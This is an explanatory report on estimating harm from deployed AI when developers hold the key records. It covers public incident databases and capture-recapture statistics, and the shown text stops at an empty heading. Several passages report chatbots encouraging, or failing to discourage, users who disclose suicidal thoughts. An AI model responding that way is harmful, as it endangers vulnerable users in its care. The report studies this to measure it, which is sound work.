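# Estimating harms from deployed AI systems when the developer controls the data

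## What outsiders can see of harm from deployed AI

Estimating harm from deployed AI means working out how often AI systems in ordinary use injure, defraud, misidentify or otherwise hurt people. The developer that built the system, or the deployer that runs it, usually holds the records that would allow the most direct count. Everyone else relies on news reports, court filings, complaints and whatever regulators publish.

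Developers can see far more than outsiders about self-harm linked to chatbots. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of documented AI harms. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, based on the roughly 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by that December. OpenAI's figure includes people who told the chatbot about suicidal plans but were not harmed by it, and it doesn't show how many were. But OpenAI can search the conversations to find out which ones went badly, while outsiders who rely on the database have only the eight reported cases.

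### Who holds which records

Outsiders cannot read a company's log of how people use its AI system. The log contains conversations for a chatbot, driving data for a robotaxi, and applicants' scores for a hiring tool. Even the log is not a full record of harm. A chat log ends when the user closes the window, so the company would have to learn from a family, a coroner or a newspaper if somebody died afterwards.

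Hospitals track adverse events, but most electronic health records do not mark which decisions an AI system informed, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. A hospital can therefore know that a patient was harmed but cannot find out how often AI played a part in such cases. Employers do not have to disclose when software screened out a candidate, so a rejected applicant may have good grounds for a complaint without knowing it.

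Courts hold detailed files, but only on the cases that somebody chose to bring. These files contain allegations, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that an alleged harm is not the same as a harm that happened, even when it has a legal theory behind it. Regulators receive mandatory reports about some systems but mostly have no duty to publish them, with vehicle crashes the main exception. Victims know best what happened to them, but their accounts tend to reach the public second-hand. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, and all of them came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from a child's own account.

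*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes the purpose of such systems as letting companies, users and victims pass what they know to a body that oversees the product. Most uses of AI have no such system, and databases compiled largely from press reports serve as a substitute.

### The public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on submissions, and human editors decide which to include. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, mostly by passing on articles they happened to read. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. In practice, the test is whether the harm would probably have happened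 in much the same way without the system. A near harm might be a bank employee stopping a customer from wiring money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. In mid-November the newest entry on its front page was number 1828, though the total is probably slightly lower because editors retire duplicate records. The number of incidents also doesn't show how many people were harmed. Incident 1824, for example, is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

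The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). It had about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, up from 14,530 in the spring. Software selects the entries from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. Hazards made up more than a third of the entries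 in the spring.

Automatic sorting produces some odd entries, and a simple count gives each the same weight. Articles that appear more than four days after an event first registers are likely to become a separate event. The list for 4 December 2026 has two entries, both classed as hazards, for the same fall in the price of bitcoin over investors' fears that AI would break its cryptography. Other single entries cover a speech by the head of MI6 about AI risks, a year of AI-assisted fraud in Brazil with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais, and the case of an elderly man in Taiwan whom bank staff stopped before he lost anything.

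The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue page *AIAAIC Repository*. Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it. The repository has the broadest scope of the three. AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* invites cases of demonstrable harm and also cases where a system's opacity contributed to a backlash, so an entry need not involve a victim. On 5 May 2024, the repository had 905 entries and the AIID had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

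The three databases provide close to a single view of AI harm. The AIID and AIAAIC both draw primarily on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and AIM share many of their sources. A harm that no journalist covered will probably be missing from all three.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that must happen before a harm becomes an entry in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm and recognise that an AI system caused it. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining harms dropped out at each step, one in 64 would be entered. A fatal collision with a self-driving car would easily pass every step. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain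 postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never produce an entry, because no single borrower can see the pattern and no reporter looks for it.

### What a count mixes together

Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AI incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. These figures don't show that AI became 50% more dangerous each year, because a raw count is the product of three quantities. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists them as how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, the amount of exposure, and the chance that somebody observes and reports the harm. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held.

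Here is an invented chatbot over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the database | 2% | 4% |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 60 |

The number of entries triples even though each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm and total harm rises by only half. Suppose instead that the press had lost interest in the second year and only 1% of harms had reached the database. It would show 15 entries, and an outsider would see a decline even though 500 more people were harmed than the year before. Someone who has only the bottom row cannot tell these situations apart.

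A pattern like the one in the table may have occurred with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that total harm rose between 2024 and 2025 while harm per conversation fell, but they had to assume that OpenAI's published percentages held for every other chatbot. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Harm per conversation is the measure that would show a regulator whether the product is getting safer, and the estimate of it depends on numbers that a company chose to publish about itself.

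Exposure is public in very few areas. Self-driving cars are the best case, since California requires companies that test them there to report collisions and also has records of the autonomous miles driven. Santoro reviews other areas and finds no usable figure. Nobody keeps a register of synthetic videos, and hiring-software vendors do not report how many decisions their products influence. Unknown exposure also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have enormous numbers of users and get a lot of press attention, so they could top such a ranking even if their products were safer than average.

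The chance of being reported also changes, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the press. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, attributes the cluster to reports of manipulated videos around the country's election, which led an editor to look more closely at local coverage and then search for earlier incidents that the foreign press had missed. Over longer periods, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing trends. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but each failure gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper judges the second effect to be much stronger, which would mean that the databases are falling further behind. This is a suspicion, and testing it would require an estimate of the unreported cases.

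A company's internal figures are also imperfect measures of harm. The number of accounts it bans for misuse depends on how much it spends on detection, and includes accounts banned before any harm occurred.

### Adding the lists together

An obvious remedy is to pool every list and remove the duplicates. A case here is one countable unit of harm under a stated definition, such as one death or one crash. If one database has 40 cases of some harm, another has 30, and 10 cases are on both lists, there are 60 distinct cases, so the true number is at least 60. *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) explains that merging registries of people killed in wars gives an incomplete and unrepresentative sample with unknown biases, and so only a lower bound on the deaths. Adding a fourth or fifth list can raise the bound, but it doesn't show how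 far the bound is below the true number.

Even the lower bound holds only if every entry is a true case and all duplicates have been removed. If 15 of the 60 entries are mistaken allegations, near misses or warnings about the future, the lists establish only 45 cases. If whoever merged the lists missed 5 duplicates, the total comes out at 65 instead of 60. AI databases are prone to both errors. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in AIM that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. They nonetheless argue that underreporting is so severe that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. They may well be right, but their argument depends on missing cases outnumbering overcounted ones, which nobody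 can check without some idea of how many cases are missing.

Capture-recapture is a family of methods for estimating that missing number, first used to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably held about a quarter of the fish in the lake. This assumes that marked fish are no easier or harder to catch than the others. Statisticians later applied the idea to lists of people, where the cases that appear on two or more lists correspond to the marked fish. Census offices compare a census with a separate survey to estimate how many residents the census missed, and epidemiologists use the method to correct disease registers that draw on incomplete sources. When applied to human populations, it is usually called multiple systems estimation. Its first use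 for war deaths was in Guatemala. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recount that three incomplete sources together documented more than 54,000 killings there, and that the overlaps between them gave an estimated total of more than 132,000. The estimate helped to support the case that the Guatemalan army had committed genocide against the Maya.

AI harm is also recorded in several incomplete lists, but their sources make the method hard to apply. The public lists draw on the same newspapers, so each is a poor check on the others. The privileged log would add the most, but the company whose product is in question decides what goes into it, who may search it, and often whether an entry matches a case in the newspaper. It is an open question whether outsiders can still credibly estimate the total harm caused by AI when the company controls one of the lists, the matching between them, or both.

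## Estimating missed cases from two overlapping lists

Suppose delivery robots in a city sometimes injure pedestrians, and two groups record the injuries. Journalists have recorded 120 (list A), and a consumer office has recorded 90 (list B). Thirty injuries appear on both lists, so 90 are only on list A and 60 are only on list B. Together, the two groups know of 180 distinct injuries.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many injuries neither group knows about. List B contains 30 of the 120 injuries on list A, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all the injuries in the city, the total is four times its 90 entries, or 360. Subtracting the 180 known injuries leaves 180 on neither list. Starting from list A gives the same total, since it contains a third of list B's entries and 120 is a third of 360.

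If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of cases on both and N is the total, the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A large overlap means few cases are missing. If the two lists had 60 injuries in common instead of 30, they would contain 150 distinct injuries and the estimated total would be 180, so an estimated 30 injuries would be missing from both lists.

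Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain how the same formula follows from probabilities. A case picked at random is on list A with probability n₁/N and on list B with probability n₂/N. If being on one list makes no difference to the chance of being on the other, the probability of being on both is the product of these two. That probability is also m/N, and setting the two equal gives the formula. Most problems with two-list estimates arise when being on one list does change the chance of being on the other.

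### Short lists and chance

The formula has no answer when the lists share no cases, because it would divide by zero. When they share only a few, it tends to come out too high. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the robot injuries, this gives 121 × 91 / 31 − 1, or about 354. The correction changes the estimate only slightly because an overlap of 30 is fairly large.

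Even if the lists are independent, luck affects how many cases they share, so an estimate needs an interval. The transformed logit interval, which Mauricio Sadinle proposed in 2009, suits small numbers. It first adds a half to each of the three counts, which makes the estimate of unlisted injuries 90.5 × 60.5 / 30.5, or 179.5. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of 1/90.5 + 1/60.5 + 1/30.5 + 1/179.5, which is 0.257. Multiplying this by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 1.65. Dividing and multiplying 179.5 by that factor gives a 95% interval of 109 to 297 unlisted injuries, or a total between about 289 and 477. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because a slightly smaller overlap raises the total by more than a slightly larger one lowers it.

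Lists of AI harm are often so short that a single case changes the estimate. For self-harm linked to chatbots in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 18 if the lists shared one case, 9 if they shared two, and 6 if they shared all three. Chapman's version gives 13, 8 and 6, and 27 if they shared none. None of these is a believable total for products that hundreds of millions of people use every week. Chance alone doesn't explain such low estimates. More likely, the two lists don't meet the formula's assumptions.

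### The four assumptions

The estimate requires four things to be true:

- The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of cases.
- Whoever compares the lists matches their entries correctly.
- The lists are independent, so that being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other.
- All cases have an equal chance of appearing on a given list.

With only two lists, researchers can do little to check these assumptions. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* discusses all four. The population was closed because it consisted only of people who had died. Strict anonymity rules on one database made the matching hard to assess. The researchers considered independence plausible because different organisations had produced the two lists, but they had no third list to test it with. They could partly check only the fourth assumption,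 by comparing the lists by sex, age, season, place and region of death. Where the lists differed significantly, they made separate estimates for different groups.

For AI harm, whether the population is closed depends mostly on how it is defined. Past crashes stay in the population, but a database of American crashes and a database of crashes worldwide cover different sets of cases. An outsider would have to restrict both lists to the same place, period and type of harm before counting the overlap. Mistakes in matching cases between the lists would then directly bias the estimated total. If the person comparing the two robot lists missed 10 of the 30 shared injuries, the estimate would rise from 360 to 540.

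Two lists can appear dependent because some cases are more likely to be recorded than others. If injuries that required an ambulance usually reach both the journalists and the consumer office, while bruises reach neither, the lists will overlap heavily even if the two groups never communicate.

### What dependence does to the total

Among the injuries on list A, 30 are on list B and 90 are not, so the odds of being on list B are 30 to 90, or 1 to 3. Among the injuries not on list A, 60 are on list B and an unknown number are not. Independence means the odds are the same in both groups. Since 60 to 180 is also 1 to 3, the unknown number is 180.

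The odds ratio between lists, written θ, is the first odds divided by the second. It is 1 when the lists are independent, above 1 when they tend to contain the same cases (positive dependence) and below 1 when they tend to contain different ones (negative dependence). Solving for the unknown number gives

unlisted cases = θ × (only A) × (only B) / (both)

For the robot injuries, (only A) × (only B) / (both) is 90 × 60 / 30, or 180, and the total is 180 listed cases plus θ times 180:

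| θ | Share of list A's cases that are on list B | Share of all other cases that are on list B | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 90 | 270 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 180 | 360 |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 360 | 540 |
| 5 | 25% | 6% | 900 | 1,080 |

Positive dependence makes the Lincoln-Petersen estimate too low because injuries on list A are then more likely than others to be on list B, so the overlap overstates list B's coverage. When θ is 2, the consumer office has a quarter of the journalists' injuries but only a sixth of all injuries (90 of 540). Assuming that it has a quarter of all injuries gives an estimate of 360, which is too low. When θ is 0.5, the office has a third of all injuries, and the same estimate is 90 too high.

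Every row of the table has the same observed counts, with 90 cases only on A, 60 only on B and 30 on both. The model has four unknowns and the lists supply only these three counts, so no analysis of the two lists can reveal θ. Anyone making a two-list estimate has to get θ from knowledge of how people compiled the lists. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence from the overlaps, but they have to make a different assumption.

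### How lists become dependent

The simplest cause is referral, where the keepers of one list pass cases to the keepers of another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and compare referral to netting fish, setting some aside and counting those again as part of the second catch. Suppose the journalists forwarded 10 of their injuries to the consumer office, which would not otherwise have heard of them. Without those 10, list B would have 80 entries, 20 of them shared, and the estimate would be 120 × 80 / 20, or 480, which is 120 higher than the estimate with them included.

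AI databases also refer cases to each other. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Referral can also be informal. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* suggests that in Norway, if the police and labour inspectors know that somebody died at work, the doctor who examines the body probably knows too and writes it on the death certificate.

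Two lists can also be dependent because news coverage makes a death more likely to appear on both. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used its own record of arrest-related deaths and the FBI's file of homicide reports to estimate that police killed 7,427 people over eight years. Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, pointed out that 26 of the 50 states found deaths for the Bureau's list solely through public media. A killing that attracted reporters was probably also more likely to end up in the FBI's file. They concluded that the resulting average of 928 killings a year was a bare minimum.

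Lists from separate organisations may not be independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who code infectious diseases for the French hospital database often also report cases to the other registers. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may therefore leave it off every list. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used lists from a doctors' union and a memorial project, both of which had consulted social media.

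Negative dependence arises when a case's presence on one list keeps it off another. For example, an editor might skip an incident because a rival database already has it. Suppose there are 360 robot injuries and the lists start out independent, but the consumer office then deletes 10 injuries that the journalists have covered. List B shrinks to 80 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate becomes 480, which is 120 too high. The referral example has the same counts once the forwarded injuries are removed, but there 480 was correct. Nobody could tell the two situations apart without knowing what the office had done.

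People who report harm can also cause negative dependence. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues describe two of the lists behind the Guatemalan estimate, one drawn from testimonies in Catholic communities and the other from interviews by mostly left-wing organisations in communities that had supported the guerrillas. Witnesses who trusted one group were less likely to talk to the other.

Both kinds of dependence can affect the same pair of lists. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compared doctors' notifications with laboratory records. Severe cases were more likely to be notified, and a laboratory diagnosis may have made notification more likely, which would push θ up. But the researchers could not get one large hospital's laboratory records for the first three and a half months of the year, so some notified patients had no chance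 of appearing on the laboratory list, which would push θ down. The net effect is hard to guess even for people who know both lists well, and harder when one list belongs to a company that can choose which cases to hand over.

### When one list has swallowed the other

Copying is the most extreme form of dependence, and it recently prevented a planned estimate of missing aircraft accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges accident records from 128 sources into a dataset of 279,485 occurrences. Kolomiiets planned to compare it with two worldwide compilations, the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and estimate how many accidents were missing from all three. But Kolomiiets had already imported both compilations into the dataset, where they are the main sources for 21,242 and 34,754 occurrences respectively, together about a fifth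 of the total. Kolomiiets dropped the estimate because the overlap would have been "an artefact of one ingestion pipeline reading two files".

Kolomiiets adds that a statistical model of dependence would not repair this. In the robot example, suppose the consumer office copies the journalists' whole list into its own file. List B now has 180 entries, including all 120 on list A, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 120 × 180 / 120, or 180, which implies that no injuries are missing. Correcting for θ doesn't help, because the overlap no longer gives any information about the unlisted cases. No case is now only on list A, so the estimate of missing cases is zero whatever the value of θ.

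The aviation dataset records which sources contributed to each entry, so somebody could try to separate the compilations. That would undo the copying, but the lists would still depend on each other, because compilations rewrite some of the national authorities' reports and take other material from the press. Kolomiiets could also compare the dataset with the American investigators' own files, but this would only show how many records went missing during the import. A real check would need a list assembled without any of the 128 sources.

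The AI databases have not absorbed each other in this way, but they rely on much the same press, which creates a milder version of the problem. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database's largest sources of reports were the Guardian with 143, the Verge with 95 and the New York Times with 94. A story in any of these could easily reach the OECD's software and AIAAIC's volunteers too. The overlap between two such databases largely measures how well two groups of editors, or an editor and a language model, pick up the same articles, and it provides little information about harms that the press never covered.

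One remedy is to merge lists that depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* found two official sources of death records so interdependent that the researchers combined them before comparing them with church records. An outsider could likewise merge the three AI databases into a single press list and look for a second list whose cases were not found through the press. For deaths in 2015, *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* similarly paired a news-based list called The Counted with national death records.

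For AI harm, the second list might be complaints to a regulator or coroners' files. Neither would be perfectly independent of the press, since a widely reported case can prompt other victims to complain and coroners to ask about chatbots. But this dependence is probably weaker than that between two databases compiled from the same newspapers. However, merging the press databases leaves fewer lists, so a researcher who starts with three of them and one complaints file is back to two lists and an unknown θ.

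### Reporting a range of totals

An outsider who cannot determine θ can choose a plausible range for it and report the resulting range of totals. For two lists, this means putting the lowest and highest values of θ into the formula. If dependence between the robot lists is positive and θ is at most 3, the total lies between 360 and 720. If negative dependence is also possible, θ might range from one third to 3, and the total from 240 to 720. These ranges do not account for chance. Applying the transformed logit interval at both ends widens the first range to roughly 290 to 1,060.

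*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) develops intervals that include both kinds of uncertainty and uses them to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. The data came from three sources in early 2019: a field survey that recruited participants through their acquaintances, two drug treatment centres, and a crisis shelter. Together they identified 306 people. The survey reached 169 people and the shelter 90, with 56 in both, so those two lists alone gave an estimate of 272. That is fewer than the 306 people already identified, which is a sign of strong positive dependence.

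There was also a practical reason to expect it, since treatment centres and needle exchanges had helped to choose the first people for the survey. Sun and colleagues therefore assumed that θ was at least 1 for every pair of lists, and tried three different upper limits:

| Assumed range of θ for each pair | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 429 to 561 |
| 1 to 5 | 434 to 784 |
| 1 to 10 | 436 to 1,310 |

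The upper end more than doubles, but the lower end hardly moves because the direction of the dependence is known. When Sun and colleagues allowed θ to be anything from one tenth to 10, the interval ran from 306 to 1,311, where 306 is the number of people already counted. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) extends this kind of bound to more lists and to populations in which some people are easier to find than others.

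The weak point is the choice of range, because the interval can miss the true total if the true θ lies outside it. Lum and Ball tried to base the choice on evidence when they returned to the American police killings. The two official lists shared 1,681 deaths, while 1,939 were only on one and 1,704 only on the other. If the lists were independent, about 1,966 deaths would be missing from both, close to the 2,103 that the Bureau of Justice Statistics obtained by estimating separately within subgroups.

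Lum and Ball then borrowed values of θ from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists of killings and could estimate the dependence between each pair. These values typically gave a total of around 10,000 killings instead of 7,427, which raises the unrecorded share from 28% to 47%. On the published counts, a total of 10,000 corresponds to a θ of about 2.4.

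This is better than guessing, but it assumes that American police records overlap in the same way as records of killings in five countries at war. The comparison with Colombia is the most convincing, because one of the lists there came from the national police and another from media and non-governmental reports. Lum and Ball also found that the distribution of θ was surprisingly similar across the five countries. Still, the share of pairs with positive dependence ranged from 93% in Kosovo to 68% in Syria. Lists of this kind are therefore likely to be positively dependent, but we can't safely assume that any particular pair is.

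It is reasonable to assume that θ is above 1 for two AI databases that draw on the same press coverage. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then a minimum, usually higher than the pooled count, as long as the entries are genuine, the matching is sound and the overlap is large enough that chance matters little. Setting a maximum is much harder. If two of the 2025 chatbot self-harm cases were on both lists, four would be only in the AI Incident Database and one only in the OECD's monitor. The total would be 7 + 2θ, so a θ of 10 would give 27 cases. A true total of 1,000 would require a θ of about 500, far beyond anything Sun and colleagues considered for Brussels. The data in the two databases can't rule that out, because a death that no journalist connected to a chatbot has almost no chance of appearing in either.

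## Deciding what counts as a case and matching records

The Lincoln-Petersen formula combines three counts, which must all use the same unit. Suppose the journalists list robot accidents while the consumer office lists injured people. An accident that hurt three pedestrians is then one entry on list A and three on list B, and the overlap is one or three depending on who compares the lists. With these mixed units, the formula wouldn't estimate the number of accidents or the number of people injured.

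Crashes and deaths are obvious units to count. Each happens at a particular time and place, so two organisations that recorded the same death can usually match their records. Organisations can still define cases differently. Colombia has three homicide record systems that usually disagree on the number of victims, and *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012) attributes this to differences in concepts, methods and geographical coverage.

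Some AI harms exist only in aggregate. One entry in the AI Incident Database alleges that YouTube's recommendation algorithm showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, say it is unclear whether this directly harmed any individual viewer, although it may well have harmed society. Capture-recapture can't estimate a harm like a less reliable supply of information, because the method compares which cases appear on each list, and this harm has no separate cases to list. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms this diffuse.

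Other harms could be counted by the number of people affected, but the databases don't count them that way. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Each family could be a case, but the AI Incident Database has one entry for the whole scandal. *Whose Risks Count?* likewise counts a continuous episode, and any lawsuits and investigations that follow, as one incident. An estimate based on such lists would give the number of episodes rather than the number of people harmed.

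### A question that fixes the unit

Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing out a question with four parts before counting anything: the subject (who is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. For the robots, the question might be "Among pedestrians who share pavements with delivery robots in this city, how many does a robot injure badly enough to need medical treatment in a calendar year?" This wording excludes bruises and counts an accident that seriously injures three pedestrians as three cases.

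Their own estimate for chatbots uses a different unit. It counts conversations in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages them or fails to discourage them. They estimate about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. This doesn't contradict the handful of individual cases in the incident databases, because the estimate counts bad responses rather than injuries, and one person can account for several of them.

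Composite news stories, which describe many cases without separating them, don't fit any such unit. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model apply their question to the AI Incident Database, the assessed number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Neither entry can be matched with one on another list, because neither is about a particular person.

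Crash records are also hard to match when one entry covers several crashes. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A crash register would list each accident separately, so the entry would match all of them or none. An analyst has to split the entry into individual crashes if the sources allow, and otherwise leave it out.

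Much of the news about AI risk describes no particular event. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,000 news reports about AI. Six hundred were about risks, but only 193 of those described a concrete incident, which required an identifiable main actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and either a time or a place. These details are a sensible minimum for matching a case to a record on a second list.

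### When the lists record different events

A chatbot company's log contains a conversation about suicide but not the death that may have followed, while a coroner's file records the death and mentions the conversation only if somebody looked for it. Most records in either set have no match to find, because the user did not die or the person who died had not discussed suicide with the chatbot.

Comparing coroners' records with a company's records requires a kind of case that could appear in both, such as a suicide within 30 days of a conversation in which the person told a chatbot about suicidal plans. The coroner would have to examine phones or ask families about chatbots, and the company would have to find out which of its users had died. Someone would then have to match an account, perhaps under a nickname, to a name on a death certificate, and usually only the company could do that.

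The 30-day window is arbitrary. A one-year window would include more deaths in which the chatbot played a part, but also more that had nothing to do with it.

### Entries that are not true cases

Some people who die by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot would have died anyway. Paeth and colleagues think it may be impossible to know whether an AI system caused a particular harm. The company's records may not settle the question either, since logs can be incomplete or destroyed.

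Incident databases do not settle what counts as a case. *Whose Risks Count?* accepts a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported, much as the AI Incident Database does. Other entries may not count as incidents under a stricter definition. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* gives the example of an AIAAIC entry that does not meet the OECD's definition, about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions.

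False entries can distort a capture-recapture estimate by much more than their own number. Suppose a third of the robot injuries found on only one list are false, perhaps because a cyclist caused the injury and a witness blamed a robot. Removing them leaves 60 injuries only on list A, 40 only on list B and 30 on both. The lists now have 90 and 70 entries, so the estimate is 90 × 70 / 30, or 210 instead of 360. Removing 50 false entries lowers the estimate by 150 because each one made the other list look less complete than it was.

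The effect is smaller if false entries are just as common in the overlap. If a third of the shared entries are also false, 20 remain, and the estimate is 80 × 60 / 20, or 240. This could happen when two AI databases repeat a mistaken allegation from the same newspaper.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, developed a correction for false entries. They wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in a Georgia registry had suffered a recurrence. An existing reporting system flagged possible recurrences, some of them wrongly. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients, and trained staff checked their medical records. Such a sample shows what share of flagged cases are true, and it also finds true cases that nobody flagged. The estimate is

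N = p × (flagged cases) + (true cases found only in the sample) / s

where p is the share of flagged cases that are true and s is the share of unflagged patients who are in the sample.

Suppose the city has a register of 10,000 robot deliveries, and an inspector investigates a random 1,000 of them. Twelve of the 1,000 are on the journalists' list of 120, and the inspector confirms an injury in 8 of those 12, so p is two thirds. The inspector also finds 20 injuries in the sample that the journalists missed. The estimate is ⅔ × 120 + 20 / 0.1, or 280 injuries in total.

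This correction requires a register of everyone who could have become a case, which outsiders seldom have for an AI system. It also requires a conclusive check of whether each case is true. Medical records can show that a cancer came back, but no check can show whether someone would have survived if a chatbot had answered differently. It is probably better to count deaths that followed a defined kind of conversation, and ask separately what share of them the chatbot caused.

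### Matching names, dates and places

Once a case has been defined, someone has to decide which entries on different lists describe the same one. This is called record linkage, and researchers who study war deaths have a well-developed procedure for it. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on human rights violations, combines software with human judgement to match records, as its *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains.

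The first step is cleaning, which puts names, dates and places into a common format. HRDAG's *How we make sure that nobody is counted twice* describes how sources in Kosovo spelled the same name in Albanian, Serbian or English, made typing errors, and left out details or contradicted each other.

The second step is to select candidate pairs, since there are quickly too many possible pairs to compare them all. Sadinle (2018), in *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation*, worked with three lists of civilians killed in and around San Salvador during El Salvador's civil war. The lists had 2,089 records in total, or 2,180,916 possible pairs. Ruling out every pair with very different given names or family names left 699. With larger lists, HRDAG might start with pairs of deaths from the same region or month.

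The third step is to compare the candidates field by field. Sadinle graded each difference from 0 (none) to 3 (large), except for place, which either agreed or did not. An invented pair would come out like this:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | Jose | Jose | 0 |
| Family name | Martinez | Martines | 1 |
| Year of death | 1982 | 1982 | 0 |
| Month of death | March | March | 0 |
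| Day of death | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Municipality | Soyapango | Soyapango | 0 |

The last step is to decide whether each pair of records matches. A statistical model compares how common such a pattern is among true matches and among records of different people. The four-day difference above is only weak evidence against a match, because Sadinle considered the day of death unreliable. In HRDAG's procedure, software classifies each pair and assigns a confidence level. Human reviewers check a small subset, the software updates its rules, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers are satisfied. The software then groups the matched pairs, since three or more records may describe the same death.

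Matching records depends on having enough detail to recognise a person. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) counted 59,648 killings in Syria between March 2011 and November 2012 after removing duplicates, and it included only fully identified victims. A news story that described someone only as "a teenage user" would not meet that standard.

### What matching errors do to the total

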